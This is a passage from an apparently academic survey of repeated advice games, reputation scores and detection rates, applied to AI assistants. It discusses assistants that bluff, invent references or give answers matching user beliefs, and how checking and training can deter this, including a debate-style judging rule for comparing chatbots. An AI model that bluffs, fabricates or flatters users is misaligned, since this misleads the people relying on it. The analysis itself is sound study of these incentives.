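| 0.005 | 99.0 | 0.25 | 10,000 |

If users discover half of all errors, the threat deters any bluff that gains the advisor less than about twelve answers' worth of business, but if they discover one error in 200, it fails to deter a bluff worth a third of an answer. A lower detection rate makes the relationship last longer, so the advisor has more to lose, but W only doubles when the detection rate falls to a hundredth of its original value. A longer horizon helps more. With d = 0.999, the threat would deter bluffs worth up to about 2.3 answers even if users discover only one error in 200.

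The last column shows the rule's drawback. Honest advisors also make mistakes, so users leave them after 1/(γe) answers on average. At a detection rate of 0.5, this halves the relationship's value to an honest advisor, which would be 100 if users never left over an error. Users also lose an advisor that is right 98% of the time.

If the threat of leaving works, no advisor bluffs, and every error that users discover is an honest mistake. Users still have to leave after an error, because advisors would start to bluff if they expected users to forgive. This is the main difference from the last section, where users lowered their trust only because an error was evidence about the advisor. Pei describes the same problem for experts in general. If users cannot monitor an expert perfectly, giving the expert a reason to behave well requires some wasteful punishment even when nobody breaks the rules.

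### Why a shorter punishment can do better

Cartels have a similar problem. Member firms agree to limit their output to keep the price high, but each is tempted to sell more in secret. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied how a cartel can deter such cheating when demand is uncertain. A low market price may mean that a member has cheated or only that demand was weak. In their model, when the price falls below a threshold, the firms compete without restraint for a period and then go back to limiting output. Because the competition is temporary, the cartel survives weak demand, and the prospect of lower profits during that period still deters members from cheating.

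Users of an advisor could likewise leave for a fixed number of answers, T, and then return. The value of an honest relationship becomes:

v / (1 − d(1 − γe(1 − dᵀ)))

Suppose a bluff gains the advisor 1 and the other numbers are as before. At a detection rate of 0.5, users need to stay away for only five answers to make bluffing unprofitable. The relationship is worth 95.4 to an honest advisor, compared with 50.3 if users left for ever. At a detection rate of 0.05, they need to stay away for 55 answers, and the relationship is worth 96.0, compared with 91.0 if they left for ever. At 0.005, bluffing is profitable even if users leave for ever.

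The two values of about 96 are close for a reason. To deter a bluff, the punishment has to cost the advisor at least g/(γD). An honest advisor suffers it with probability γe per answer, so its expected cost is:

γe × g/(γD) = g × e/D

The detection rate cancels out because, when users discover errors less often, the punishment has to be harsher but honest advisors suffer it proportionally less often. Here the loss is 1 × 0.02/0.5, or 4% of the value of each answer. This holds only if the required punishment is no harsher than leaving forever.

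The loss from punishing honest advisors depends on which errors users punish. Suppose that invented references make up only a tenth of an honest advisor's errors (0.2% of its answers), while a bluff raises the chance of one by 25 percentage points. If users punish only invented references, the punishment must be twice as heavy but falls on honest advisors a tenth as often, so the loss drops from 4% to 0.8%.

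This agrees with later work on cartels by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti. Pearce explains, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that punishing more outcomes less severely is generally less efficient, because the wider set of outcomes separates good behaviour from bad less well. Short punishments are therefore better than permanent ones when permanent ones are harsher than deterrence requires. Users who can choose which errors to punish do better to punish a few informative ones severely than every error mildly.

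### Whether users will carry out the threat

The punishment hurts the user too, however long it lasts. After an error, the user and the advisor would both be better off if they agreed to forget it and continue as before. An advisor that foresees this agreement has no reason to fear the threat of punishment. Game theorists call this problem *renegotiation*.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, analyse distrust as punishment when an expert and a decision-maker face a new problem in every period. Their example is the television comedy *Yes Minister*, in which the politician's only source of information is a long-serving official. They read the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you" as a strategy of total distrust, in which the decision-maker ignores the expert for ever after one detected lie. This punishment is an equilibrium because it is babbling, meaning that the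 expert's messages carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them. But neither of them really wants to carry it out.

They therefore consider only equilibria that satisfy a condition proposed by the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin. In such an equilibrium, there is never a point at which both sides would prefer to switch to what the equilibrium prescribes at some other point, so a decision-maker who punishes the expert must do at least as well during the punishment as before it.

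The condition rules out the best outcome for the decision-maker, in which the expert always tells the truth and the decision-maker makes full use of it. A punishment would have to be just as good for the decision-maker, and only the same behaviour is. But the expert can gain by lying under that behaviour, so it would not be a punishment. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the decision-maker cannot even get close to this outcome if each state calls for a different action and the two sides' interests conflict at least a little.

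The decision-maker can still get truthful advice by offering the expert something in return. A customer might pay a seller slightly more than necessary, or sometimes buy a product that is not a perfect match. If the seller lies, the customer can withdraw this concession for a while, and the threat is believable because the customer benefits from carrying it out. For a paid AI assistant, a refund after a discovered error might work this way, because the user would gain from claiming it. In one of the settings analysed, the decision-maker can obtain less when the expert is more biased.

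Users who have an alternative are in a stronger position than the politician. If a rival assistant is just as good and users lose nothing by switching, leaving hurts only the advisor. Schottmüller (2016), in *Too good to be truthful*, models a user with an outside option that is better than an incompetent advisor but worse than the best advice from a competent one. The advisor can recommend either what suits the user or what earns the advisor a bonus. An advisor of doubtful competence has to be careful, because the user may fire it after one bad recommendation. An advisor with an excellent reputation can push the bonus option, because the user may blame a bad result on bad luck.

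The user responds by sometimes firing even highly regarded advisers after bad recommendations. This threat is believable because these advisers give advice only just good enough to leave the user indifferent between keeping and firing them. So even the most competent adviser almost surely loses its position eventually, and an adviser is safest when the user is unsure how competent it is. The model gives the user a reason to distrust an adviser whose competence is not in doubt.

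Users of an AI assistant would also find it hard to punish its developer by leaving, because when there are millions of users, one departure has almost no effect. Nobody will give up useful answers merely to discipline the developer, so users will leave together only if leaving is best for each of them individually. That is true in a babbling equilibrium, where the answers have become uninformative. But an assistant's answers come from its training and do not get worse when people stop listening. A user who returns a week after discovering that the assistant invented an article will find it about as accurate as before, and so has good reason to start using it again.

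## What a record of discovered errors leaves out

Most of an assistant's record consists of answers in which nobody has found an error, but some of those answers are wrong. How much a user can learn about the assistant from answers with no known errors depends on the detection rate, γ.

### What a clean record is worth

Take the assistants from the earlier example, where a good one gets 2% of its answers wrong and a poor one 20%. If users discover one error in twenty, they will discover an error in 0.1% of a good assistant's answers and 1% of a poor one's. The likelihood ratio for a hundred answers without a discovered error is:

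(0.999 / 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5

Suppose a good assistant makes errors in 2% of its answers, a poor one makes errors in 20%, and users discover 5% of errors. After a hundred answers with no discovered errors, a user who was 90% sure of having the good assistant should be about 96% sure. If users discovered every error, the same record would be (0.98 / 0.80)¹⁰⁰, or about 650 million, times as likely with the good assistant as with the poor one. At a 5% detection rate, a hundred answers with no discovered errors provide about as much evidence as four or five that the user has checked thoroughly and found correct.

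A discovered error is equally strong evidence at any detection rate, but an answer with no discovered error is weaker evidence when users discover fewer errors. It therefore takes 12 such answers to offset one discovered error if users discover every error, and about 250 if they discover one in twenty.

These figures assume that the user knows γ. If the user instead thinks γ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.005, a hundred clean answers favour the good assistant by only 1.5 to 1. If the user knew that γ was 0.25, roughly the average of the two, the ratio would be over 100 to 1. Uncertainty about γ lowers the ratio because a clean record is also evidence that errors are going unnoticed. For a user who began 90% sure that the assistant was good, the hundred clean answers raise the probability that γ is 0.005 from 50% to 75%.

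### Why a public score overstates honesty

Many users never see the individual answers behind a reputation, only a score. Arcaklioglu and Eksin work out what happens to such a score when some lies go undetected. Their phone seller describes good phones truthfully and lies about a share u of the defective ones. After each phone, the platform updates the seller's score:

new score = (1 − ρ) × old score + ρ × λ

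Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the score reacts. The value of λ is 1 if the seller disclosed a defect and 0 if someone detected a lie. Otherwise, λ equals the old score, so the score does not change. These cases include both good phones and undetected lies, which look the same in the record.

If the seller keeps lying at the same rate, the score settles around:

(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

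Suppose the seller lies about 20% of defective phones and the detection rate is 10%. Out of 100 defective phones, it discloses the defect in 80 and lies about 20, and two of the lies are discovered. The record then has 82 entries, 80 of them honest, so the score settles near 0.976, although the seller's true honesty rate is 0.8. Anyone who takes the score literally will think the seller lies about only 2.4% of defective phones.

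Arcaklioglu and Eksin call this gap the credibility premium. It disappears if the seller always lies or never does. At a detection rate of 10%, the gap is widest for a seller who lies about 76% of defective phones. That seller is honest about only 24% of defective phones but would have a score of 0.76.

### Users who correct for missed errors

A *face-value user* reads the record as if it held every error. Arcaklioglu and Eksin compare buyers of this kind with buyers who know the detection rate and work backwards from the score r to the lying rate:

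u = (1 − r) / (1 − (1 − γ)r)

For a score of 0.976 and a detection rate of 10%, this gives the correct answer of 20%.

In the paper's default case, 30% of phones are good, the detection rate is 30%, and the share of buyers who accept a claim of "excellent condition" equals the probability they assign to the claim being true. Against face-value buyers, the seller does best by calling half of the defective phones excellent. It then describes 65% of its phones as excellent, and its score settles at 0.769. These buyers believe the score, so they think an "excellent" phone has a 65% chance of being good, and 65% of them buy. The seller therefore sells 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.4225, phones per period.

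The true chance that a phone the seller calls "excellent" is good is only 46% (30% divided by 65%). Buyers who correct for missed lies work this out, and 46% of them buy, which reduces sales to 0.300. The seller would sell just as many by always telling the truth, since everyone would then believe its claims about the 30% of phones that are good. Lying about every defect would also give 0.300.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that, when the score adjusts slowly, everything the seller gains by managing its score comes from buyers who fail to allow for undetected lies. The gain is 0.123 sales per period in the default case, 0.335 at a detection rate of 5%, 0.020 at 80%, and zero if every lie is detected. But if buyers do allow for undetected lies and mind missing a good phone more than buying a bad one, the seller still does best by lying about every defect.

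Scores are also hard to compare between settings with different detection rates. With the other default values unchanged, the paper's formulas imply that a seller facing a detection rate of 10% would choose to be honest about 37% of defects and have a score of 0.85. At a detection rate of 50%, it would be honest about 56% of defects, but its score would be only 0.72 because buyers would catch more of its lies.

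Users need to know the detection rate, γ, to make the correction, and they cannot learn it from the discovered errors alone. If a buyer sees the score of 0.976 and assumes a detection rate of 30% when the true rate is 10%, the buyer will estimate the lying rate at about 8% instead of 20%. Because earlier research found that scores on real platforms are inflated, Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers take scores at face value. They do not claim that this behavior is an equilibrium, so their results describe what a seller can gain from naive buyers but do not explain why buyers stay naive.

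### When building up credibility to exploit it pays

Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that, in the limit where a seller's score adjusts very slowly, holding the score at the best single level is at least as good for the seller as any cycle of being honest until the score is high and then lying until it is low.

Suppose the seller lets its score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and then rebuilds it. It makes extra sales by lying while the score falls, but gives up the same number while rebuilding. Its sales per period over the whole cycle are therefore an average of what it would make by holding each score it passes through. In the default case, the seller would make 0.397 sales per period by holding its score at 0.9 and 0.405 by holding it at 0.6. Both are below the 0.4225 it would make at 0.769, so a cycle that passes through these lower-selling scores must make fewer sales per period than staying at 0.769.

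A seller whose score is above the best level can still make a one-time gain by lying more until the score falls to that level. In the simulations, a seller that starts with a score of 0.95 makes about seven extra sales this way. Repeatedly raising and lowering the score can also increase earnings if some sales matter more than others. When demand rises and falls by half over a season of 200 periods, a seller earns 5.4% more by building up its score before the peak and lying most when demand is highest. Sobel's enemy had the same reason to tell the truth about a small decision and lie about a large one. The seller's gain is negligible if the season lasts 1,000 periods, because the score then has time to settle at each stage.

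A cost of switching between honesty and lying can have a similar effect, because longer phases mean fewer switches. But this applies only to sellers that must be completely honest or completely dishonest at any given time. A seller that lies about a random half of its defective phones never has to switch.

Cycles can arise without any of these conditions if buyers see only recent history. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a market where each new buyer is fully rational but sees only the last few periods of the seller's record. A buyer who sees that the seller recently cheated knows the seller is an opportunist. Trust still grows gradually, because the seller wants a clean recent record by the time the cheating drops out of view. Buyers who know the seller is an opportunist can profit from this "reputation bubble" at the expense of later buyers, who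 do not know.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin attribute the contrast to what buyers have to infer. Buyers in Liu and Skrzypacz's model have to work out what a short record implies about a strategic seller, while buyers in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model respond to a score by a fixed rule. Knowing the detection rate is therefore not always enough to protect users, who may also need to know what happened before the record began.

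Some sellers can erase that history themselves. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), customers see how often a firm took each action but not how long it has been in business. The paper describes this assumption as reasonable where firms can erase records and customers cannot tell how much is missing. Erasing half of the discovered errors would distort the score in the same way as halving the detection rate.

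### Honest mistakes and unconfirmed answers

The phone seller knows about every defect it hides, whereas many wrong answers from an assistant are honest mistakes. The score formula can be adapted to them, although Arcaklioglu and Eksin do not do this themselves. In their model, every honest disclosure enters the record. Many correct answers from an assistant are never confirmed, so let c be the probability that the user confirms a correct answer. Among the answers whose truth the user learns, the share that are right is:

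observed accuracy = c(1 − e) / (c(1 − e) + γe)

Unless the assistant is always right or always wrong, this matches its true accuracy, 1 − e, only if c = γ. The table uses invented rates to show how far apart the two can be for an assistant that gets 10% of its answers wrong.

| Who is judging | Correct answers confirmed (c) | Errors discovered (γ) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor who looks up every second reference | 50% | 50% | 90% |
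| A student who often meets correct facts again but rarely sees wrong ones contradicted | 50% | 5% | 98.9% |
| A help desk that hears mostly from people whose answer failed | 2% | 50% | 26.5% |

People who know AI assistants mainly from news stories about invented references are in the same position as the help desk. The student would be even more misled if they assumed that every answer nobody has contradicted is correct. The apparent error rate would then be γe, or 0.5%.

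To correct the observed accuracy, a user needs only the ratio of the two rates:

true odds of a right answer = observed odds × γ/c

In the student's case, multiplying the observed odds of 90 to 1 by the ratio of one tenth gives true odds of 9 to 1. Checking answers at random would make the ratio 1, so the observed odds would need no correction.

### When discovery depends on the user

The calculations above treat the detection rate as fixed, but for most advice it depends on what users do. Users discover an error only if they act on the answer, check it or come across something that contradicts it.

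In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main model, a defect can be discovered without a sale, for instance by inspectors or mystery shoppers. In another version, only a buyer can discover a defect, and the seller earns 7% to 14% more because fewer lies are discovered. For a given rate of lying, the seller also has a better score with wary buyers than with trusting ones, because wary buyers buy fewer phones and so find fewer defects.

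Distrust can therefore prevent users from discovering that they were wrong to distrust an advisor. In the earlier example, one discovered error left a user 47% sure that the assistant was good. Checking more answers could restore the user's confidence, but a user who stops using the assistant will stay at 47%. Too much trust is easier to correct, because a user who keeps acting on bad answers will eventually discover some of the errors.

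Other users respond to an error by checking more, which raises the detection rate. Someone who goes from checking one answer in twenty to one in two will discover ten times as many errors, even if the assistant is no worse than before. A user who takes the record of discovered errors at face value would see the increase as proof that the assistant had become worse.

Users are also more likely to check answers that surprise them. Suppose that half of an assistant's errors agree with what the user already believes, and that the user discovers 1% of these but 19% of the others. The overall detection rate is 10%, but 95% of the discovered errors are ones that contradicted the user's beliefs. The user may conclude that the assistant's mistakes are easy to spot. This is a particular risk with language models, since Byun and Wilder found that the models' errors tend to go in the same direction as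 people's.

### What users can achieve without feedback

Users sometimes never find out whether an answer was right, but they can still compare the advisor's messages with what they know about the world. If an editor knows that about half of all submissions deserve publication, a referee who praises all of them gives the editor no information.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012) turn this idea into a strategy in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*. In their example, the state is L or R with equal probability, and the user wants to choose the action that matches it. The advisor always prefers the R action. In a single round, it would always report R, so the user would ignore it. With many rounds, the user can group them into long blocks and allow each report in only half the rounds of a block. Once the advisor has used up its quota of one report, the user takes the action matching the other report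 until the block ends.

The advisor can now obtain only a limited number of R actions. An R action is worth more to it when the state is R, so it does best by reporting truthfully most of the time. The user averages close to 1.5 per round, compared with 1 for ignoring the reports, without ever learning whether any particular report was true.

In that model, the advisor sees what the user does and can stop giving useful information if the user departs from the agreed behaviour. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that quotas can work even if the advisor never learns whether the user followed its advice. In one example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if it has at least a 75% chance of being good. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gains 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform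 1 passes and nothing if neither does.

In a single round, the think tank can expect to gain at most 1. If the lawmaker allows each recommendation half of the time, the think tank can recommend the good reform every time and gain 1.5 on average. If the lawmaker instead allows it to recommend reform 2 two thirds of the time, it gains about 1.67, the most it could get even by committing to a reporting policy in advance. A quarter of its recommendations of reform 2 are then wrong. The lawmaker still does better than by ignoring the advice, but worse than if the think tank were completely honest.

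The quota works here because the think tank cares only about how often each reform passes. Once the totals are fixed, it gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. An enemy like Sobel's would gain. If the two reforms are equally likely to be good, it could swap the two recommendations every time without changing how often it made each. Jain proves that if the states in different periods are independent, users cannot detect any deviation that keeps the frequencies of the messages the same. An incompetent advisor that guessed at random in the right proportions would also pass the test.

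If the state changes slowly, successive messages should be consistent, so users can also check them against each other. In another of Jain's examples, the advisor must repeat its previous message in every second period, or the user ignores it forever. The user earns 7/3 per period on average, compared with at most 2 in the static model that corresponds to simple quotas. A contradiction between two messages leads to total distrust, even though the user has not discovered that either was false.

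Users may not want to enforce quotas, just as they may not want to enforce the punishments in the previous section. When a quota runs out, the user must ignore a message that is probably true. Jain's definition of equilibrium allows this because, when blocks are long, it happens in only a small share of periods. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, also study repeated advice where both its quality and whether anyone follows it stay private. As Jain explains, they require the user's choice to be the best one available at every point. Under that stricter condition, repetition does not help an advisor whose gains do not depend on the state, as the think tank's do not.

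An advisor's past choices can also serve as a record even when nobody knows which of them were right. In *Experts and Their Records*, Frankel and Schwarz consider experts who choose between a profitable major treatment and a less profitable minor one. Customers can see which treatments an expert chose in the past but never learn which were appropriate. Even so, in one equilibrium experts always choose the treatment that is best for the customer, because they are rewarded for choosing the less profitable one.

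To use a quota with an AI assistant, a user would need to know roughly how often each answer should come up. An insurer that has an assistant screen thousands of similar claims may know roughly how many are fraudulent. Someone who asks about a journal article one day and a skin rash the next has no such figure to compare the answers with.

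## Why checking answers does not by itself stop bluffing

Quotas restrain an advisor that wants the user to act in a particular way. Many advisors instead want only to look competent, because that gets them more work. An advisor that cares only about its reputation will often misreport what it knows, even if users check every answer and learn the truth.

### Why full truth-telling fails

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study experts such as stock analysts. An analyst receives private evidence about a share, makes a forecast, and is later judged on how the forecast compares with what happened. Better analysts receive more accurate evidence, but in the basic model analysts do not know how good they are.

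Suppose the average analyst's evidence is correct 70% of the time, and the public already thinks a share has an 80% chance of rising. One analyst's evidence suggests a fall. Bayes' rule lowers the odds of a rise from 4:1 to 12:7, or about 63%, so the analyst still thinks a rise is more likely. Because a correct forecast improves the analyst's reputation, the analyst predicts a rise. Analysts whose evidence suggests a rise do the same, so investors learn nothing from the forecasts. At this accuracy, truthful reporting is an equilibrium only if the public's probability of a rise is between 30% and 70%.

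When evidence can take any value on a continuous scale, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full truth-telling is almost never an equilibrium. Suppose everyone expects a company to grow by 4%, and an analyst's evidence points to 12%. The analyst knows that such an extreme figure is probably partly noise, so the true figure is likely to be lower. If investors took reports as the analyst's raw evidence, a report somewhat below 12% would probably be closer to the outcome and make the analyst look better informed. Gentzkow and Shapiro found a similar pull towards the audience's expectations in news media.

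Investors who understand this will not take exact figures at face value, so analysts can credibly convey only part of what they know. In one example, analysts can say whether their evidence is above or below the expected value, but not by how much. Investors therefore know less than the analyst does, though they are not misled on average. Analysts do not gain from this if their pay rises in proportion to their reputation, because they then expect the same pay in every equilibrium.

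One exception is that analysts still report truthfully if their evidence is either exactly right or worthless, and no report other than the truthful one has any chance of being exactly right. Another is that some analysts who know their own ability may exaggerate, because better analysts more often have good reason to hold extreme views.

### Why an uninformed advisor guesses

Ottaviani and Sørensen's analysts always have some evidence to report. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) considers advisors who may know nothing about the answer. It quotes Daryl Morey's account of a job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey, where the interviewers told him he was not certain enough in his opinions. He replied that this was because he wasn't certain. They said that clients were paying half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure of what he said.

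In Backus and Little's model, some questions are unanswerable, meaning that even the best advisor cannot know the answer at the time, though it may come to light later. For example, an economist may have to estimate demand from data that cannot reveal it, or a pundit may have to call a very close election.

The question has two possible answers. A competent advisor learns the right one if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it is unanswerable. An incompetent advisor learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable, but knows that it is incompetent. The advisor then gives an answer or says that it doesn't know, and the user makes a decision. Afterwards, the user may learn the true answer, whether the question was answerable, both, or neither.

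Suppose 60% of advisors are competent, 30% of questions are answerable, and the two answers are equally likely. The advisor then knows the answer 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3). In another 42% of cases, a competent advisor faces an unanswerable question, and in the remaining 40% the advisor is incompetent. If all advisors are honest, saying "I don't know" lowers an advisor's reputation from 60% to 42/82, or about 51%.

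Suppose the user expects honesty and always learns the true answer. An uninformed advisor that guesses will be right half of the time, and the user will then be certain that it is competent. A wrong guess reveals the bluff, but a competent advisor facing an unanswerable question has as much reason to bluff as an incompetent one. The user therefore learns only that the advisor was uninformed, and its reputation falls to 51%, the same as if it had admitted its ignorance. Guessing thus gives the advisor an expected reputation of 76% and never leaves it worse off than admitting ignorance.

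Users would soon stop expecting honesty. In equilibrium, every uninformed advisor guesses, so a correct answer raises an advisor's reputation only to 66%, while a wrong one lowers it to 51%. Guessing therefore leads to an average reputation of 59%, which is still better than the 51% from admitting ignorance.

Bluffing makes the user's decisions worse. In the model, the correct answer is either 0 or 1. The user picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores 1 minus the square of its distance from the correct answer. Without advice, the best choice is 0.5, which scores 0.75. Honest advice would raise the average score to 0.795, but advisors that always guess raise it only to 0.758. Bluffing therefore removes more than four fifths of the value of the advice.

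### Checking whether the question had an answer

Only a competent advisor knows when a question is unanswerable. Backus and Little show that users can exploit this if they later learn whether the question was answerable.

If the question turns out to have been unanswerable, "I don't know" was the right response for any advisor, so an advisor that said so keeps its reputation of 60%. An advisor that answered must have been bluffing, and the user can conclude that it was incompetent. A competent advisor that knows the question is unanswerable therefore has no reason to guess.

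An incompetent advisor risks exposure whether it guesses or admits ignorance. If it says "I don't know", there is a 70% chance that the question was unanswerable and it keeps its reputation of 60%. Otherwise its reputation falls to zero, because a competent advisor would have known the answer. Its expected reputation is therefore 42%. If it guesses and the user checks only whether the question was answerable, it has a 30% chance of passing as competent and a 70% chance of exposure. Its expected reputation is then at most 30%, so it does better to admit its ignorance.

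The table gives the advisor's expected reputation if it admits ignorance and if it guesses, assuming the user expects honesty. The last column shows how much the advisor must care about the user's decision, relative to its own reputation, for honesty to be an equilibrium.

| What the user learns afterwards | Incompetent advisor: admit / guess | Competent advisor with an unanswerable question: admit / guess | Weight on the decision needed for honesty |
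|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% / 100% | 51% / 100% | 1.95 |
| The true answer | 51% / 76% | 51% / 76% | 0.98 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 42% / 30% | 60% / 0% | Any weight above zero |
| Both | 42% / 15% | 60% / 0% | None |

A user who believes a guess will score 0.5 on average, while a user who hears "I don't know" will score 0.75. If the user learns the true answer, guessing raises the advisor's reputation by about 0.244 and lowers the user's average score by 0.25. To admit ignorance, the advisor must therefore care about the decision almost as much as about its reputation. Backus and Little (2020), in *Supplemental Information for “I Don’t Know”*, prove that when users learn nothing or only the true answer, uninformed advisors who give the decision less than the required weight never admit ignorance.

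The third row needs some weight on the decision for a different reason. If the user never learns the true answer, an advisor that knows it but cares only about its reputation gains nothing by giving it. Even a slight concern for the decision breaks the tie in favor of the right answer.

If advisors care only slightly about the decision, checking whether questions are answerable makes every advisor honest by itself only if the share of answerable questions is at most p / (1 + p), where p is the share of advisors that are competent. This limit is 37.5% in the example and can never reach half. If half of the questions were answerable, incompetent advisors would guess half of the time, and the user's average score would be 0.795, compared with 0.806 when 37.5% are answerable. More answerable questions can make the advice worse because they make bluffing safer. Above 62.5%, incompetent advisors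 always guess while competent ones remain honest, so saying "I don't know" proves that an advisor is competent.

Backus and Little assume that the user always receives this information. If users instead checked whether the question was answerable for only half of the responses, and learned nothing about the rest, an incompetent advisor could expect a reputation of 47% from admitting ignorance and 65% from guessing. In this example, users would have to check about 80% of responses to keep every advisor honest, or about 64% if they also learned the true answer each time they checked.

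Backus and Little suggest that other experts could do the checking. Referees for economics journals, for example, often ask whether a study's data could have answered its question, rather than whether its estimate is right. For the same reason, Backus and Little suggest that companies should have experts manage other experts.

### How much depends on what users may believe

The claim that checking the truth never produces honesty depends on what users may conclude from a wrong guess. Backus and Little use *Markov sequential equilibrium*, a solution concept that requires advisors to behave alike if their options have the same consequences for them. It also prevents users from inferring that an unexpected answer came from one such advisor rather than another. When users check only the truth, an incompetent advisor and a competent one with an unanswerable question face the same consequences,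 so users cannot conclude that a wrong guess came from the incompetent one.

Without this restriction, users could treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. A guess would then be equally likely to give the advisor a reputation of 100% or zero, for an average of 50%. Admitting ignorance gives 51%, so honesty would narrowly be an equilibrium. If one answer had a 60% chance of being right, guessing it would again be better for the advisor's reputation than admitting ignorance.

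Backus and Little argue that such harsh beliefs are not credible. If advisors sometimes guess for reasons unrelated to their competence, both kinds of uninformed advisor will guess equally often, and a wrong guess will leave an advisor with a reputation of 51%. They acknowledge that their restriction applies only when the advisors' incentives are exactly the same, and that small differences could allow many more equilibria. In practice, incompetent advisors may well be more reckless. But the conclusion here holds even if the two kinds guess at very different rates. In this example, a wrong guess would look bad enough to keep advisors honest only if incompetent advisors made stray guesses at least 42 times as often as competent advisors with unanswerable questions.

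Checking only whether answers are true also fails to stop bluffing when reputation is rewarded differently. A guess can't leave the advisor worse off than admitting it doesn't know, so even a very cautious advisor will guess if it gains anything from looking more competent. Checking whether the question was answerable can deter bluffing, but this depends more on how reputation is rewarded. Suppose users keep only advisors with a reputation of at least 70%. An honest admission never leads to a reputation above 60%, so an incompetent advisor has nothing to lose by guessing and a 30% chance of passing as competent.

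The form of the reward matters more when advisors can choose how far their advice can be checked. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who can recommend a treatment to everyone or only to patients who meet a certain condition. Including the condition makes the advice more accurate if the expert is competent, but it also lets patients learn about the expert's competence from the result. An expert who would lose more from a fall in reputation than gain from an equal rise may leave the condition out.

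### A judge who chooses between two speakers

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that competition between experts does not change how honestly they answer if their evidence is independent, given the truth and their abilities, and each expert's expected reward is a weighted average over the possible abilities of all the experts. They note that the second condition excludes a market where the expert with the best reputation gets the whole reward.

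*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* studies a contest of this kind. One speaker is an expert who knows the true number, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. Each names a number between −1 and 1, and a judge who wants to find the expert must choose one of the speakers. The judge also has a rough estimate of the true number, off by at most, say, 0.5. If only one speaker's number is within 0.5 of the estimate, the judge knows that this speaker is the expert. If both are, the judge has no reason to favor either speaker.

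If the judge tossed a coin in such cases, the quack would choose numbers near the middle, because they are more likely to fit the judge's idea. The judge can remove this advantage by favouring the more extreme number, choosing it with a probability that rises from 50% to 83% as it becomes more extreme. The quack then does equally well with any number, and the expert does best by telling the truth. With this rule, the judge picks the expert about 79% of the time, and no other rule or form of debate could do better.

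The main change from Ottaviani and Sørensen's model is that speakers are rewarded for being chosen, not directly for what the judge believes about them. The judge can therefore give different rewards even when its beliefs are equal, and can use these ties to encourage honesty.

This restores truth-telling only for the expert. The quack still bluffs every time, since neither speaker can admit ignorance and the judge cannot reject both. The result also requires the judge to break ties in a particular way, with no personal reason to do so. The paper's main application is to people who compare two chatbots' answers during training, where only one chatbot has access to the relevant source. It cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that answers matching users' beliefs do better in human preference data, which suggests that real evaluators may favour the safer answer instead.

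The proof also covers two imperfectly informed chatbots if the weaker one has only a degraded version of the stronger one's information. It does not cover two chatbots with independent, unreliable sources.

### A question with no answer in the assistant's sources

Suppose a user gives an AI assistant a folder of clinical trial reports and asks how many participants dropped out of one trial. None of the reports contains the figure. In Backus and Little's terms, the question is unanswerable from the folder, although the trial's organisers know the answer. A competent assistant would notice that the figure is missing.

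If the assistant says the reports show that 14 people dropped out, the user could check the number by asking the organisers, but a lucky guess would pass this check. Searching the reports for the number would expose a bluff even if the number happened to be right. This is often the easier check, since the user already has the reports but may never hear from the organisers. The search has to be thorough, however, because a user who overlooks the number will blame an assistant that reported it correctly.

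Most questions people ask about their documents probably have answers in them, so checking only whether a question is answerable may do little to discourage an incompetent assistant from guessing. Suppose 90% of questions are answerable and users start out 60% confident in the assistant. If users expect honesty, an incompetent assistant can expect a reputation of 6% from admitting ignorance and 90% from guessing. But a question about a number has many possible answers, unlike the questions in Backus and Little's model. If a guess has a 1% chance of being right and the user also checks the figure, guessing gives an expected reputation of only 0.9%. For questions like this, checking both the source and the answer can make honesty worthwhile even when unanswerable questions are rare.

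The comparison assumes that an incompetent assistant knows it is incompetent. A real assistant might mistake the number of people who missed an appointment for the number who dropped out, and report the wrong figure in good faith. Rewarding the assistant for admitting ignorance will not prevent that error, because it does not recognise its ignorance.

An assistant's incentives come from its training, so the developer can check answers during training and penalise wrong ones directly. To do this, it can ask questions whose answers it has deliberately left out of the documents. The developer can also choose how many of the questions are unanswerable, whereas the users in Backus and Little's model must take the mix of questions as given.

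## Why checking can produce conformity, silence and excessive caution

The advisors Backus and Little describe bluff because giving an answer makes them look better than admitting they don't know. Other advisors know something useful but worry that saying it will make them look bad, so they repeat what users already believe or keep quiet. More checking fixes some of these faults and makes others worse.

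### Agreeing with the audience

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a news outlet that wants only profit, which grows with its reputation for accuracy. A high-quality outlet always learns which of two answers is right and reports it. An ordinary outlet has evidence that is usually right, and it can report either answer. The outlet knows its own quality, but readers, who want only the truth, do not.

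The outlet has a reason to slant its reports because readers use them to judge how good its information is. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information. This is rational, because poor sources are wrong more often than good ones, and until readers can check a report, their own belief is their best guide to the truth.

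Suppose readers are 70% sure that a new tax will reduce employment and 50% sure that an outlet is high-quality. A high-quality outlet's evidence is always right, while an ordinary outlet's is right 80% of the time. In 100 cases like this, readers expect a high-quality outlet to report the answer they favour 70 times. An honest ordinary outlet would report it only 62 times (70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2). If readers expected the outlet to report honestly, reporting the favoured answer would raise its reputation from 50% to 53%, and reporting the other answer would lower it to 44%.

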